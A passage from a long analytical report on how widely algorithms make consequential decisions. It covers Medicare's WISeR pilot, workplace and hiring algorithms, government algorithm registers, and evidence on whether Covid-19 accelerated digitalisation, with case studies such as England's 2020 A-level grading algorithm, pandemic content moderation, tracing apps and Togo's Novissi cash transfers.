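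About a month before the launch, Ohio's company, Innovaccer, told CMS that its software was not ready and that it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready. Those approvals would have been as fully automated as any in the programme, but no algorithm would have assessed whether the patient needed the treatment.

WISeR has changed how much care people receive. Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett compared the six states with the rest of the country, before the launch and in the six months after it. Steroid injections into the spine fell by 15.0% relative to their earlier level and the other targeted services by 19.5%, according to HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026). The researchers could not tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. The comparison also does not separate the effect of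 AI from that of prior authorisation itself, which could deter doctors with extra paperwork even if people handled every request.

Delays may also have played a part. CMS promised answers within 72 hours, but one request went unanswered for 83 days. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports that by the end of March the agency had demanded explanations or improvement plans from at least four of the six companies. In May the Government Accountability Office found that CMS should have submitted the programme to Congress before starting it (Fu, *Medicare AI program made them suffer in pain. Now they want answers*).

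WISeR is small despite the attention it has received. In *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model*, KFF expected it to have a modest effect in the first year because relatively few people use the services it applies to, and those services make up a small share of outpatient spending.

### Managing and hiring workers

Algorithmic management means using software to do part of a manager's job, such as setting shifts or rating performance. The highest figures for its use come from an OECD survey of more than 6,000 managers. The survey found that 90% of firms in the United States use at least one such tool, compared with 79% in France, Germany, Italy and Spain and 40% in Japan.

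A firm counted as a user if it had just one of 15 tools, including software that records working hours. The definition even covers collecting data about workers without processing it. The OECD acknowledges that this breadth explains the high totals. Tools with more serious consequences are rarer, and only 14% of firms across the six countries use software to penalise poor performance.

Surveys of workers give lower figures for particular decisions. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre surveyed 70,316 people across the EU in 2024 and 2025, according to Social Europe's *The Algorithmic Workplace*. The centre's *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025) reports that algorithms automatically set the schedules of 24% of EU workers and allocate tasks to 21%. Only 2% are subject to strong forms of both digital monitoring and algorithmic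 management.

Other surveys give widely different figures. *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (De Micheli, Dente and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Parliament, cites one survey that found algorithmic management affecting 42.3% of workers, another that put the share at 51.3%, and a third in which 14.5% of firms used it. Research for the Commission found that a quarter of workplaces automate decisions that managers used to make (Desmarais, 2025, *1 in 4 European workplaces make decisions with algorithms and AI*). Findings on where algorithmic management is most common also differ. Denmark has the highest share in the 42.3% survey, at 70%, while the Joint Research Centre finds the practice most frequent in Spain, Poland, Ireland and Romania.

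Despite these differences, De Micheli and colleagues conclude that most of the tools assist managers rather than fully automate their decisions. Shift scheduling is probably the main exception, since a worker may get a rota that no manager has looked at closely.

The evidence on hiring is thinner. Shaping Tomorrow's *The Manager in the Machine* (2026) reports that more than 90% of employers use automation to filter applicants. It also describes a Stanford study of 4 million applications that one company's algorithm screened for 156 employers. The study found clear racial disparities that the company's audits had missed because they looked only at overall results. If many employers buy the same algorithm, it can reject the same person at all of them.

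"Filter" could mean rejecting applicants who lack a required licence, or ranking everyone and leaving the choice to a recruiter. The difference may not matter much to an applicant whom the software ranks 400th, because the recruiter who formally makes the decision may never open the application.

### Credit and trading

Lenders have scored applicants by computer for decades, yet no major regulator appears to publish how many loans software refuses without human involvement. The closest British figures come from a 2024 survey of financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority. About 55% of the firms' uses of AI involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. The survey covered finance as a whole and counted uses of AI, not decisions, so a system that handled every credit card application at a large bank would count the same as one that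 sorted its mail. A survey of AI can also miss the simplest automated refusals, in which a fixed rule rejects anyone below a certain score.

The Bank for International Settlements' figure of 59% for currency trading does not separate trading by algorithms from trading by people. Even if it did, it would be of little use for measuring decisions about people, because trading algorithms mostly make decisions for the firms that run them.

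### The figures side by side

| Sector | What was counted, and by whom | Newest figure | What the algorithm does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online content | Platforms' restrictions over 180 days, 2026 (European Commission) | 3.8 billion, with 43% marked fully automated | Decides alone in those 43%, by the platforms' own labels |
| Benefits and tax | Australian agencies with legal authority to automate, 2025 (OAIC) | 4 of 23 disclose that they do | Mostly applies simple rules, often alone |
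| Health insurance | US insurers selling individual plans, 2025 (Humphreys) | Of 76, 52 use or are considering AI for approvals and 9 for refusals | Approves some requests, or sorts them for staff |
| Medicare's WISeR | Refusals by two companies in three months, 2026 (EFF) | More than 20,000 | Can approve alone, but a clinician must review refusals |
| Management, by firm | Managers in six countries (OECD) | 90% in the US, 79% in four European countries, 40% in Japan | Ranges from recording hours to penalising staff |
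| Management, by worker | EU workers, 2024–25 (Joint Research Centre) | 24% for schedules, 21% for tasks | Allocates shifts and tasks automatically |
| Hiring | Employers, second-hand (Shaping Tomorrow) | More than 90% filter applicants automatically | Sorts, and sometimes rejects |
| Credit and other finance | UK firms' uses of AI, 2024 (Bank of England and Financial Conduct Authority) | 2% fully autonomous | Mostly supports staff |
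| Currency trading | Turnover, April 2025 (Bank for International Settlements) | 59% electronic | Unknown, since the figure includes people's trades |

### Why there is no total

Amsterdam and Helsinki had set up public registers of algorithms by 2020, when reframe Tech, a German project on algorithms, described them as possible models for others. Several national governments now have similar registers, but they list different things, which makes it hard to get a total for government from them.

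The Dutch register of algorithms used by ministries, councils and other public bodies had roughly a thousand entries in 2025, covering simple rules as well as AI. Britain has told central government departments to publish a record of each important algorithmic tool, whether or not it uses AI, but Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found only 33 records in January 2025. Canada requires federal departments to assess the effects of an automated decision system before using it, and to publish the result. Its separate register of AI systems began in late 2025 with about 400 entries. American federal agencies publish yearly inventories of their AI uses. The 2024 inventories, as first published, listed more than 1,700 uses, and agencies marked 227 of them as possibly affecting people's rights or safety.

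A longer list does not mean that a government automates more. The Dutch state had about thirty times as many entries as the British state, probably more because of differences in reporting than differences in use. Each entry is also a single system, so a program that calculates millions of benefit payments counts the same as a chatbot that gives a library's opening hours.

Officials can also leave systems out. When researchers mapped automated decision-making across government in the Australian state of New South Wales, the state's ombudsman said their work captured only one point in time and that voluntary reporting "will not be sufficient" to keep track (FST Media). From 10 December 2026, Australia's federal privacy law will require the organisations it covers to state in their privacy policies when a program makes or substantially shapes decisions that significantly affect people (Mondaq).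 These policies should show which organisations automate decisions and what kinds, but not how many.

Asking only about AI can also miss simpler automated systems and count AI that makes no decisions. One Australian regulator published a statement that it did not use AI in its decisions without human oversight, but the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner found that it used an automated system to calculate fees. The statement can still be true, because a fee calculator doesn't need AI. An insurer that uses AI only to write advertisements can also truthfully say that it uses AI.

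### How the answer changes with the denominator

Algorithmic decisions by online platforms vastly outnumber all others. At the rate in the EU database, platforms make 20,000 fully automated decisions in a little over three minutes, whereas two WISeR companies took three months to refuse that many requests. The gap would be even wider if the database included ordinary ranking, such as choosing which posts appear at the top of a feed.

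Counting the people affected gives a more useful picture. About 200 million people work in the EU, so if 24% have their schedules set automatically, that is nearly 50 million, many times the number of patients in WISeR. However, a bad schedule usually does less harm than a refused treatment.

Algorithms make some important decisions alone, especially about payments that follow a fixed formula. In health insurance, software approves requests, while people remain formally responsible for refusals. Hiring may be the area where algorithms have the most unacknowledged power, because a low ranking can end an application without anyone recording a decision. Among management tools, those that penalise staff are much less common than those that assign work. This evidence supports the view that algorithms take part in a large share of important decisions, but not that they make most of them alone.

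### Have AI agents started to decide?

The counts above do not separate AI agents from other software, so they would not show whether an agent had read a patient's file, asked the doctor for missing documents and issued a refusal. In the EU database, for instance, a platform can mark a decision as automated whether an agent or a simple word filter made it.

There is no good evidence yet that agents regularly make consequential decisions about people on their own, but there is also no count that could rule it out. One place to look is WISeR, where AI companies handle requests from start to finish, though EFF notes that little is known about the systems they use, and the rules require a clinician to review each refusal.

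AI may have more influence through the people who use it at work than through automated systems. The Joint Research Centre found that 30% of EU workers use AI in their jobs, most often for writing, but also for planning, scheduling and advising customers. A caseworker might ask an AI assistant to summarise a long file and never notice that the summary left out the most important fact. The agency would record a human decision, and the assistant might not appear in a register of automated systems.

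## Did the Covid-19 pandemic speed up digitalisation, and did the change last?

Records of digitalisation go back well before 2020 and show a sharp jump that year. The online share of sales has since returned close to its pre-pandemic trend. Home working in Europe roughly tripled between 2019 and 2021, and that increase may have lasted better. The evidence that any of this led to more automated decisions is much weaker. Most counts of such decisions began after 2020, so they cannot show whether the pandemic increased them.

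### The great accelerator

By early 2021 people were calling the pandemic the "great accelerator" of digital transformation, according to *The COVID-19 pandemic and trends in technology* (2021), a paper from the London think tank Chatham House. The modest version of this claim is that lockdowns made people and organisations do in months what would otherwise have taken years.

An article in The Conversation makes the stronger claim that changes in education, health, policing and welfare will all follow a model much like the one Zuboff describes, in which automated platforms watch people online to predict and influence what they do. It calls the next phase the "uberisation of everything", meaning that computer code replaces government institutions the way Uber's app replaced regulated taxis.

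The article's main example is online advertising. While a page loads, software sorts the visitor by predicted behaviour and auctions the chance to show them an advert. The right advert might raise someone's chance of doing what the advertiser wants from 80% to 85% or 90%. The example shows how online activity can feed automated decisions, but advertising worked this way before the pandemic, and welfare offices don't use such auctions. Welfare offices and police forces could have digitalised faster without letting algorithms decide any more cases.

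### What executives told McKinsey

The best-known figures come from a July 2020 survey of executives by the consulting firm McKinsey. Its report, *How COVID-19 has pushed companies over the technology tipping point*, says that companies had sped up the digitisation of their operations and their dealings with customers and suppliers by three to four years, and the growth in the share of their products that were digital by seven years.

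These "years" depend on which earlier period McKinsey used for comparison. Executives estimated that, on average, 20% of their customer interactions were digital in June 2017, 36% in December 2019 and 58% in July 2020. The share rose by about 6.4 points a year before the pandemic, so the 22-point jump during it equals a little over three years of growth at that rate. But the average was still 20% in May 2018, so the earlier rise took place in 19 months, at about ten points a year. At that rate, the jump equals just over two years of growth.

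The share could also rise without any growth in digital business. If a company's branches closed while its website stayed as busy as before, nearly all its remaining customer interactions would be digital.

McKinsey's figures on speed are weaker still. Executives said that expanding remote work took 10.5 days on average, and that it would have taken 454 days before the crisis. They gave both answers during the crisis, so the 454 days is a guess made with hindsight. Just over half said their companies had not made such changes earlier because the changes were not a top priority. The comparison may therefore show how little companies had wanted remote work rather than how hard it was to introduce.

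Most executives expected the technology-related changes to last, but nobody could know in July 2020 whether they would. McKinsey also sells advice on digital change, so it has a commercial interest in the answer.

### A jump, a higher level or faster growth

A hypothetical chain of shops made 10% of its sales online in 2019, and that share was rising by one percentage point a year. Without a pandemic, the chain would expect to reach 11% in 2020 and 16% in 2025. Lockdowns instead pushed the share to 16% in 2020.

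If the jump is temporary, the share returns to its old path and is 16% in 2025. If the pandemic has permanently raised the level, the share stays five points above the old path and reaches 21%. If it has also made growth faster, say two points a year, the share reaches 26%.

In every case the share is well above its 2019 level, so a comparison with 2019 alone is weak evidence that the change lasted. The pandemic's effect could be temporary even if the share never fell. If the chain's online share stayed at 16% for five years while the old trend caught up, the pandemic would have brought some online sales forward, but the share in 2025 would be the same as it would have been without the pandemic.

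### Online shopping in the United States

The US Census Bureau has estimated the online share of retail sales every quarter since 1999. *E-Commerce Retail Sales as a Percent of Total Sales*, from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED database, gives the figures up to early 2026, and the Bureau's *Quarterly Retail E-Commerce Sales* (2026) adds the second quarter. A straight line through the 20 quarters from 2015 to 2019 rises by about 0.86 percentage points a year. The table extends that line to 2026.

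| Second quarter of | Actual online share | Share on the 2015–19 trend | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 16.3% | 11.3% | 5.0 |
| 2021 | 14.6% | 12.2% | 2.4 |
| 2022 | 14.2% | 13.0% | 1.2 |
| 2023 | 15.3% | 13.9% | 1.4 |
| 2024 | 16.1% | 14.8% | 1.3 |
| 2025 | 16.3% | 15.6% | 0.7 |
| 2026 | 17.1% | 16.5% | 0.6 |

About an eighth of the original jump remains, a difference of 0.6 points. That is about $12 billion of the $1,986.5 billion in total retail sales in the second quarter of 2026. From 2022 to 2026 the online share rose by about 0.7 points a year, slightly less than before the pandemic.

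Online shopping made up nearly 18% of US retail sales in the third quarter of 2026, according to PYMNTS's *eCommerce Captures Nearly a Third of US Retail Sales Growth* (2026). This figure may not be comparable with the earlier 17.1%, because the Census Bureau had said that it would revise its earlier estimates in the same release. Online sales grew by 10.4% over the year and all retail sales by 5.6%, so the online share rose by about 0.8 percentage points, again close to the old pace.

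The result depends on the choice of trend. A line through 2018 and 2019 alone predicts 17.3% for the second quarter of 2026, slightly above the actual share. During the 2010s, the share grew by about 10.6% a year, from 4.2% to 11.2%, and at that rate it would now be above 21%. No share can grow like that forever, so the straight lines are probably the fairer test. They suggest that the jump was mostly temporary and that any lasting rise was small.

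### Shopping in other countries

Online spending followed a similar pattern across other economies as in the United States. In *Back to Trend* (2022, revised 2023), Alcedo, Cavallo and colleagues used Mastercard payments in 47 economies to compare the share of spending made without the card present with each country's trend in 2018 and 2019. Weighted by spending, this online share was 3.1 percentage points above trend at its peak and 0.6 points above it in April 2023, when the revised data end, so about a fifth of the jump remained.

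The online share for restaurants and bars rose from 7.3% in 2019 to 32.6% at the peak, but by April 2023 it was below trend. *E-commerce During Covid* (Cavallo, Mishra and Spilimbergo, 2022), an earlier version of the research, had found a longer-lasting shift in restaurants and retail. Little more than a year of extra data reversed the finding for restaurants, which is a good reason to distrust claims from 2020 or 2021 about permanent change.

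Alcedo and colleagues attribute the surge to lockdowns combined with government payments to households, which gave people money they could spend mostly online. Most of the effect disappeared when the lockdowns and payments ended, except at drugstores, clothing shops and electrical shops.

The payments data are a poor guide to telehealth (medical care by phone or video). Online spending stayed above trend in parts of healthcare, but a hospital bill paid over the phone would count as online spending. The two-year baseline is also short, and Mastercard's records leave out cash.

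Alcedo and colleagues measured the proportion of firms that had ever sold online and of consumers who had ever bought online. Both proportions kept rising while the online share of spending fell back, so a lack of know-how probably had not been holding online shopping down. This counts against the common expectation that the change would last because shops and customers had learned to trade online, although a count of firms that have "ever" sold online tends to rise anyway. A shop that built a website in 2020 may well have kept it, along with its customer records, even if most of its customers went back to buying in person.

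### Home working and office computers

Home working is the change most likely to last. In Europe, 5% of workers usually worked from home before the pandemic, 10% in 2020 and 16% in 2021, according to *Digitalization during the COVID-19 Crisis* (Jaumotte, Li and colleagues, 2023), a study for the International Monetary Fund. The 2021 share ranged from 7% in Greece to 25% in Finland.

Working from home, unlike ordering a restaurant meal online, had advantages that did not depend on lockdowns. Americans who could work remotely saved an average of two hours a week on commuting. But many European countries still had restrictions in 2021, so we cannot tell from these figures how much of the rise was permanent.

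The share of workers in advanced European economies who used a computer with internet access also rose from 56% to about 62% over two years, faster than the earlier trend. Most of this extra growth came in countries where fewer workers had used computers. In 2019 the share was 38% in Greece and 82% in Sweden. Greece's share then rose almost 20% above its trend, while the shares in Denmark, France, Germany and the Netherlands fell slightly below theirs.

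Firms had a good reason to keep the equipment, since Jaumotte and colleagues found that more digitalised industries lost less output per hour and fewer working hours in 2020. But other signs of a deeper change faded. American industries spent more on software per employee in 2020, then reversed part of the increase in 2021. The share of job adverts for digital occupations also rose and then fell back.

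Jaumotte and colleagues conclude that firms mostly bought what they needed to operate without in-person contact and did not overhaul their production methods.

### How an online form can lead to an automated decision

Digitalisation could nevertheless plausibly lead to automated decisions. When someone claims unemployment benefit on paper, a clerk has to read the claimant's handwriting and perhaps a letter from a former employer. An online form puts the claimant's last wage and the date the job ended into separate boxes, so a program can compare them with the legal limits at almost no cost, without a clerk first having to type them in.

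A surge in claims then gives the office a reason to use such a program. In the United States, more than six million people filed new unemployment claims in a single week in spring 2020, compared with just over 200,000 in a normal week before the pandemic. If a clerk takes half an hour per claim, 10,000 extra claims take 5,000 hours of work. New clerks take weeks to train, and some existing clerks may be ill.

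Emergency rules can remove the remaining obstacles to automation. An office might normally have to interview each claimant or see original documents, and these may be the only steps a program cannot carry out. A government in a hurry may also skip the tests and consultations it usually requires before buying a new system.

None of these steps is inevitable. The online form may go to a clerk's inbox. The office can borrow staff from elsewhere, or pay everyone first and check later. Emergency rules can expire. Public bodies also can't assume that everyone will use the form. In 2025, 93% of people in the EU used the internet every week, but 40% lacked basic digital skills, according to Eurostat's *Digitalisation in Europe* (2026).

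Online shopping usually involves automated decisions, because software chooses which products and adverts a visitor sees. More visits to online shops therefore mean more such decisions, though most are minor and their number falls if customers return to physical shops. In welfare, policing or employment, by contrast, somebody has to choose to automate the decision, and the digitalisation figures do not record that choice.

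### Did automated decisions increase?

None of the studies above counts automated decisions before and after 2020. McKinsey came closest when it asked executives about "advanced technologies in business decision making". They said it took about 25 days to increase the use of such technologies, compared with the 635 they would have expected before the crisis. But that category could include a manager who began to consult a computer's sales forecast. The figures also measure only how quickly companies that made the change did so, not how common the change was.

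A proper test would need monthly figures on solely automated decisions from the same organisations, starting a few years before the pandemic. Researchers could then compare offices that faced a surge, such as those handling unemployment claims, with offices that did not. The EU's database of platform decisions cannot be used for this because it only started in 2023.

Indirect evidence mostly counts against a general acceleration. Jaumotte and colleagues found that the use of advanced tools such as AI and big data changed much less during the pandemic than basic computer use. They attribute this to the greater planning and investment such tools need, which make firms less likely to adopt them in response to a short-term disruption.

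However, this evidence has a large gap because it leaves out simple rule-based programs, such as one that checks a claimant's last wage, which an office could have set up quickly in 2020.

### The later growth of AI

The rival explanation is that automation was already spreading before the pandemic, and that better AI models caused most of the growth after it. Computerised credit scoring, Robodebt and Michigan's unemployment fraud system support the first claim, since all three began well before 2020. They show that the pandemic did not start the automation of serious decisions, but not how fast automation was growing.

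For the second half there are good figures on firms. Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025) gives the share of EU businesses that used AI, as measured by the EU's statistics office, Eurostat:

| Year | EU businesses using AI |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 7.65% |
| 2023 | 8.06% |
| 2024 | 13.48% |
| 2025 | 19.95% |

The share of businesses using AI rose by 0.4 percentage points between 2021 and 2023, then by almost 12 points in the next two years. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the steep growth began soon afterwards. Firms could use AI without building their own systems. Even in 2021, 53% of the businesses that used AI had bought ready-made software or systems, according to Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence in enterprises* (2024).

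These figures start after the first lockdowns, so they cannot rule out a jump in 2020. Firms can also use AI without letting it make decisions. dpa-AFX's *EU Survey Highlights Growing Use Of AI In European Companies* (2026) reports that 42% of the small and medium-sized firms surveyed used AI or algorithmic management, but only 2% described the decisions as fully automated.

Those who see the pandemic as a great accelerator could reply that its effect was delayed, because firms put their records online in 2020 and this made it easier to adopt AI once better models arrived. This is reasonable, and researchers could test it by checking whether the places that digitalised most during the pandemic adopted AI faster afterwards than similar places that digitalised less.

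Greece does not fit this well. It had the second-largest pandemic increase in computer use among the countries that Jaumotte and colleagues studied, yet in 2025 it was still among the EU countries where the fewest businesses used AI. But Greece started far behind, and without the pandemic it might rank even lower. A fair test would compare many countries or firms that started from the same level.

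## What happened when pandemic decisions were given to algorithms?

The Berlin non-profit AlgorithmWatch published two surveys of the automated systems that governments used against Covid-19. The first, *Automated Decision-Making Systems in the COVID-19 Pandemic*, came out on 1 September 2020 and covered 16 European countries, with comparisons from elsewhere. It lists tracing apps, thermal scanners, face recognition and apps that enforced quarantine. In Moscow, for example, an app told people in quarantine to send a selfie to prove they were at home, and automatically fined them 4,000 roubles if they missed the message. Hundreds of people, perhaps thousands, said bugs had caused their fines.

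The survey's researchers in Belgium, Denmark and Portugal argued that an app that only warns people about a possible infection does not automate a decision, because the user or a health professional still decides what to do. AlgorithmWatch included such apps in the survey anyway, but noted the dispute.

The second survey, Chiusi's *Tracing The Tracers 2021 report* (2021), found too little evidence to say that apps, digital Covid certificates or AI had been central to fighting the pandemic, or even necessary. Some systems, such as those that helped distribute vaccines or assess patients' risk, may have saved lives, though nobody could say how many. Chiusi was most worried that the pandemic had made it normal to monitor everyday activities. But public resistance stopped some plans. After a backlash, Belgian police dropped a plan to check social distancing with drones, according to The Independent's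 *Group* (2021).

Chiusi also wrote that secrecy and weak oversight were already common before Covid-19, and that the pandemic confirmed these trends. That fits poorly with the idea that 2020 was a turning point. Individual cases show more clearly than surveys who controlled a system and whether anyone could take back control.

### England's A-level grades

In March 2020 the British government cancelled England's summer exams, including A-levels, which decide most university places. It wanted grades to follow a similar pattern to earlier years. Ofqual, the exams regulator, asked teachers to estimate the grade each pupil would have got and to rank the pupils in each subject. Used alone, the teachers' grades would have raised the share of A*s, the top grade, from 7.7% in 2019 to 13.9%, according to Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications*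 (2020).

Ofqual therefore used an algorithm that worked out how many of each grade a school should get before it dealt with any individual pupil. Pearson's *The Direct Centre-level Performance approach* (2020), an exam board's guide, sets out the main steps:

1. Take the school's results in the subject from 2017 to 2019.
2. Adjust them if the 2020 pupils had done better or worse in earlier exams than the school's previous pupils.
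3. Give out the resulting grades in the order of the teachers' ranking.

For each grade, the adjustment in the second step is roughly

predicted share = *c* + (*q* − *p*)

where *c* is the share of the school's past pupils who got that grade or better. National data on pupils with similar earlier results give *q*, the share expected of the 2020 pupils, and *p*, the share expected of the past ones. If both groups had equally good earlier results, *q* and *p* cancel out and the school gets its old results again.

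Take an invented school with 20 pupils a year in a subject, where the 2020 class is as strong as earlier ones.

| Grade | Past pupils, 2017–19 | Grades available in 2020 | Teachers' grades in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 12 | 4 | 6 |
| C | 24 | 8 | 7 |
| D | 12 | 4 | 3 |
| E | 6 | 2 | 0 |

The teachers expect their best pupil to get an A*. No one at the school got one in the previous three years, so the pupil gets an A. The pupils ranked third and fourth drop from A to B because there are only two As. In all, 12 of the 20 pupils end up one grade below their teachers' assessment.

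One unusually good pupil could barely change this. In Ofqual's example of the national data, 36.1% of pupils in the top tenth by earlier results got an A*, compared with 9.2% in the next tenth. If the invented class had one more pupil than usual in the top tenth and one fewer in the next, its expected number of A*s would rise by 0.361 − 0.092, or about 0.27, which is not enough for one A*. Ofqual correctly pointed out that a pupil's own earlier results did not determine their grade, but this also meant that an excellent record could not protect a pupil from a low grade.

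The same arithmetic applied to the lowest grades. At Ofqual's example school, four of 89 past pupils had failed. A similar class of 30 would be expected to have 1.35 failures, so the pupil ranked last would probably fail even if the teachers expected everyone to pass.

Ofqual chose this approach because teachers are better at ranking pupils than at predicting grades, and because some schools had been more generous than others. In tests on 2019 data, the model was accurate to within one grade for more than 90% of pupils in 51 of 55 A-level subjects. However, these tests assumed a correct ranking, because there were no teachers' rankings from earlier years. Ofqual also reported that 96.4% of the final grades were within one grade of the teachers' assessment. But every grade in the invented class is also within that margin, and a pupil can lose a university place over one grade.

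The model gave more weight to teachers' grades where a school had fewer than 15 pupils in a subject, counting current and past years together. This exception was statistically sound, since a handful of past results predicts very little, but it helped pupils in small classes, which are more common at private schools. Ofqual's own analysis found no evidence that the process had introduced bias against any social group.

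Exam boards issued the grades on 13 August. About 40% were lower than expected, according to reframe[Tech]. Pupils had to appeal through their schools on narrow grounds, and could not simply argue that they deserved better. HEPI's *A-Levels 2020* (2020) had already objected that the method judged pupils on the merits of earlier pupils at their school. It quoted the analyst Dennis Sherwood, who thought it would have been more honest to send each school its quota of grades and ask which pupils should get them.

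After protests in London and elsewhere, the government dropped the algorithm on 17 August, four days after results day. It could act this quickly because it already had the teachers' grades. Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) records that pupils received either the teachers' grade or the calculated one, whichever was higher. But this brought back the inflation and inconsistency that the algorithm was meant to prevent. At least 13.9% of grades must have been A*s, and pupils with cautious teachers did worse than those with generous ones.

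### YouTube and Facebook without their reviewers

In March 2020, YouTube and Facebook sent many of their content reviewers home. Software already found most of the videos that YouTube removed, but a person usually checked them first. YouTube now let the software remove more of them on its own. YouTube said that it had to choose between removing too little and too much, and that it chose too much.

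YouTube's transparency reports show the result.

| 2020 | Videos removed | Appeals | Videos reinstated |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | 6.1 million | about 166,000 | about 41,000 |
| April to June | 11.4 million | about 325,000 | about 160,000 |

The share of appeals that succeeded rose from about 25% to 49%, which strongly suggests that the software made more mistakes than the people had. Only 1.4% of the removed videos were reinstated, but the real error rate could be much higher, since fewer than 3% of removals led to an appeal.

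During this period, YouTube also limited the harm by mostly not issuing "strikes" for videos that no person had reviewed. A creator normally receives a strike for breaking the rules, and three strikes can close a channel. In September it told the Financial Times that it was bringing back more human reviewers, and removals fell to about 7.9 million in the third quarter.

Facebook's removals of hate speech rose from 9.6 million in the first quarter to 22.5 million in the second, partly because it had extended its detection software to more languages. Over the same period, its action against posts about suicide and self-harm fell from 1.7 million to about 900,000, because finding and judging these posts depended more on people. Facebook often couldn't offer a normal appeal. Users could say they disagreed with a decision, but Facebook did not promise that anyone would read what they wrote.

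Managers at both companies stayed in control throughout. They knew accuracy would fall, could measure it through appeals, and could reverse the policy when staff returned. Users had much less control, and those on Facebook temporarily lost most of it. Automated removal existed before the emergency and continued after it, as the EU's later count of platform decisions shows.

### Stanford's vaccine formula

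In December 2020, Stanford's hospital in California used a formula to decide which staff should get its first round of about 5,000 Covid vaccine doses. Only seven of the hospital's more than 1,300 residents and fellows (doctors in training) were on the list, though many of them were treating Covid patients every day.

MIT Technology Review published the formula, which was a simple points system. Staff got points for their age, their job and their place in the state's public health guidelines. The age points rose steadily, with a bonus for people over 65 or under 25, which excluded most trainees. Many of the job points depended on how common Covid-19 was among staff in the same role or department. Trainees move between departments, so they had no fixed location to enter. The formula did not measure how much contact a person had with infected patients.

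Each rule looks reasonable by itself, because older people are at greater risk and a department with many infections is a dangerous place to work. The designers apparently did not check the rules' combined effect, although counting the trainees on the finished list would have revealed the problem. According to a letter from the trainees, managers knew about it days before they released the list.

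The trainees protested on 18 December. One manager told them that the algorithm "clearly didn't work right", but it had correctly followed its rules, all of which people had chosen. The hospital apologised and changed its plan the same day. As in England, those who lost out could see what had happened to their whole group at once. They also worked in the building and were hard to replace.

### Tracing apps and health codes

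Most European tracing apps used Bluetooth, a short-range radio signal, to record which phones had been close to each other. If a user tested positive and agreed to share the result, the app warned the people whose phones had been nearby. In a centralised system the health authority's computer worked out whom to warn, while in a decentralised one each phone checked whether to warn its own user, and the authority never learned who had met whom.

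Early evidence on contact-tracing apps was discouraging. *ADM Systems in the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Chiusi, 2020), the introduction to AlgorithmWatch's first survey, reports that Britain dropped its first, centralised app after it detected only about 4% of iPhones in a trial. Researchers at Trinity College Dublin tested other countries' detection rules on a tram. The German and Swiss rules triggered no warnings, although around half of the pairs of phones were less than two metres apart. The Italian rule did about as well as picking passengers at random. An August 2020 review of 110 studies found no empirical evidence that automated tracing reduced transmission.

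Better evidence came from the decentralised app that England and Wales introduced that September. Chris Wymant and colleagues studied its first three months in a 2021 *Nature* paper. About 16.5 million people regularly used the app in that period, and it sent about 1.7 million warnings. About 6% of the people it warned later tested positive, similar to the rate among contacts human tracers found.

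The researchers estimated the infections averted in two ways. They modelled how many people the app warned, how likely those people were to be infected and how far they then avoided others, which gave an estimate of 284,000 (range 108,000 to 450,000). They also compared neighbouring areas where different shares of people used the app, which gave 594,000 (range 317,000 to 914,000). The second estimate could be too high if areas with more users were also more careful in other ways, though the researchers tried to allow for this. Some of them had also advised on the app's design. Even the lowest figure is a substantial benefit, so AlgorithmWatch's doubts in 2020, though reasonable at the time, were too pessimistic about this app.

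Users of the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales had a lot of control, since they could delete it or ignore its warnings, which were not legally enforceable. In one week of July 2021 the app sent nearly 700,000 warnings, and so many people stayed at home that businesses complained of staff shortages. The government then changed the app to warn fewer contacts, and closed it in April 2023.

China's health codes also estimated a person's risk of infection, but people needed them to enter offices, shops, housing compounds and metro stations. In the version Chiusi describes, people filled in a form and received a coloured code without being told the reasons for it. Green let them move freely, yellow could mean seven days at home, and red meant two weeks of quarantine.

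In June 2022 people travelled to the city of Zhengzhou to demand their savings from rural banks that had frozen their accounts. Their health codes turned red, some before they had arrived. An official inquiry found that local officials had ordered red codes for 1,317 depositors, and the city punished five officials. The officials had overridden an algorithm that had made no mistake, which shows that a human override does not always protect people. China stopped requiring the codes for most purposes in December 2022, when it abandoned its zero-Covid policy.

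The British and Chinese systems differed more in the consequences of their results than in their technology. A false warning from the British app led a cautious person to stay home for some days, while a false red code in China could confine someone who had no practical way to dispute it.

### Togo's cash transfers

Togo's government started Novissi, an emergency cash programme, in April 2020. It first paid informal workers in and around the capital, identifying them by the occupations they had given when they registered to vote. Later that year it worked with the charity GiveDirectly to reach poor people in the countryside, but it had money for only some of them and no register showing who was poorest.

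The solution combined two machine-learning models. One used satellite images and other data to pick the country's 100 poorest cantons, or small districts. Researchers then surveyed several thousand people by phone about their living standards and trained the second to predict living standards from phone records, including how often a person called, texted or used mobile money. People in the chosen cantons could apply from a basic phone without internet access. The programme paid those whose predicted spending was below $1.25 a day.

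Emily Aiken and colleagues, who helped design the system, measured its mistakes in a 2022 paper in *Nature*, focusing on exclusion errors, meaning poor people whom the programme wrongly left out. The phone-based method made 4 to 21% fewer of these errors than the government's main alternative, which was to pay everyone in certain areas. But it would have made 9 to 35% more than methods that need a full register of households. These changes are relative. If paying by area missed 60 of every 100 poor people, a 10% reduction would mean that 54 still got nothing. Novissi missed roughly half of the poorest people in the areas it covered.

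Whether that is a success depends on what it is compared with. Togo did not have a full register and would have struggled to build one during a pandemic. A later randomised study by some of the same researchers found that the payments improved food security and mental health. It also found that the phone data could help to identify poor people but did not show that the payments had made them better off.

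Refusals were hard to contest. The model used hundreds of details of a person's phone use, so a refused applicant could hardly point to a wrong fact and ask for a correction. People without a SIM card or a voter card could not apply on their own. The rural payments were temporary, and the model had not become a permanent test of who deserves help when they ended.

### South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant

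South Africa also launched an emergency grant of 350 rand a month in May 2020. It is now 370 rand, about $23. In April 2022 the government moved the grant from disaster law to ordinary welfare law, and from then on people could apply only online.

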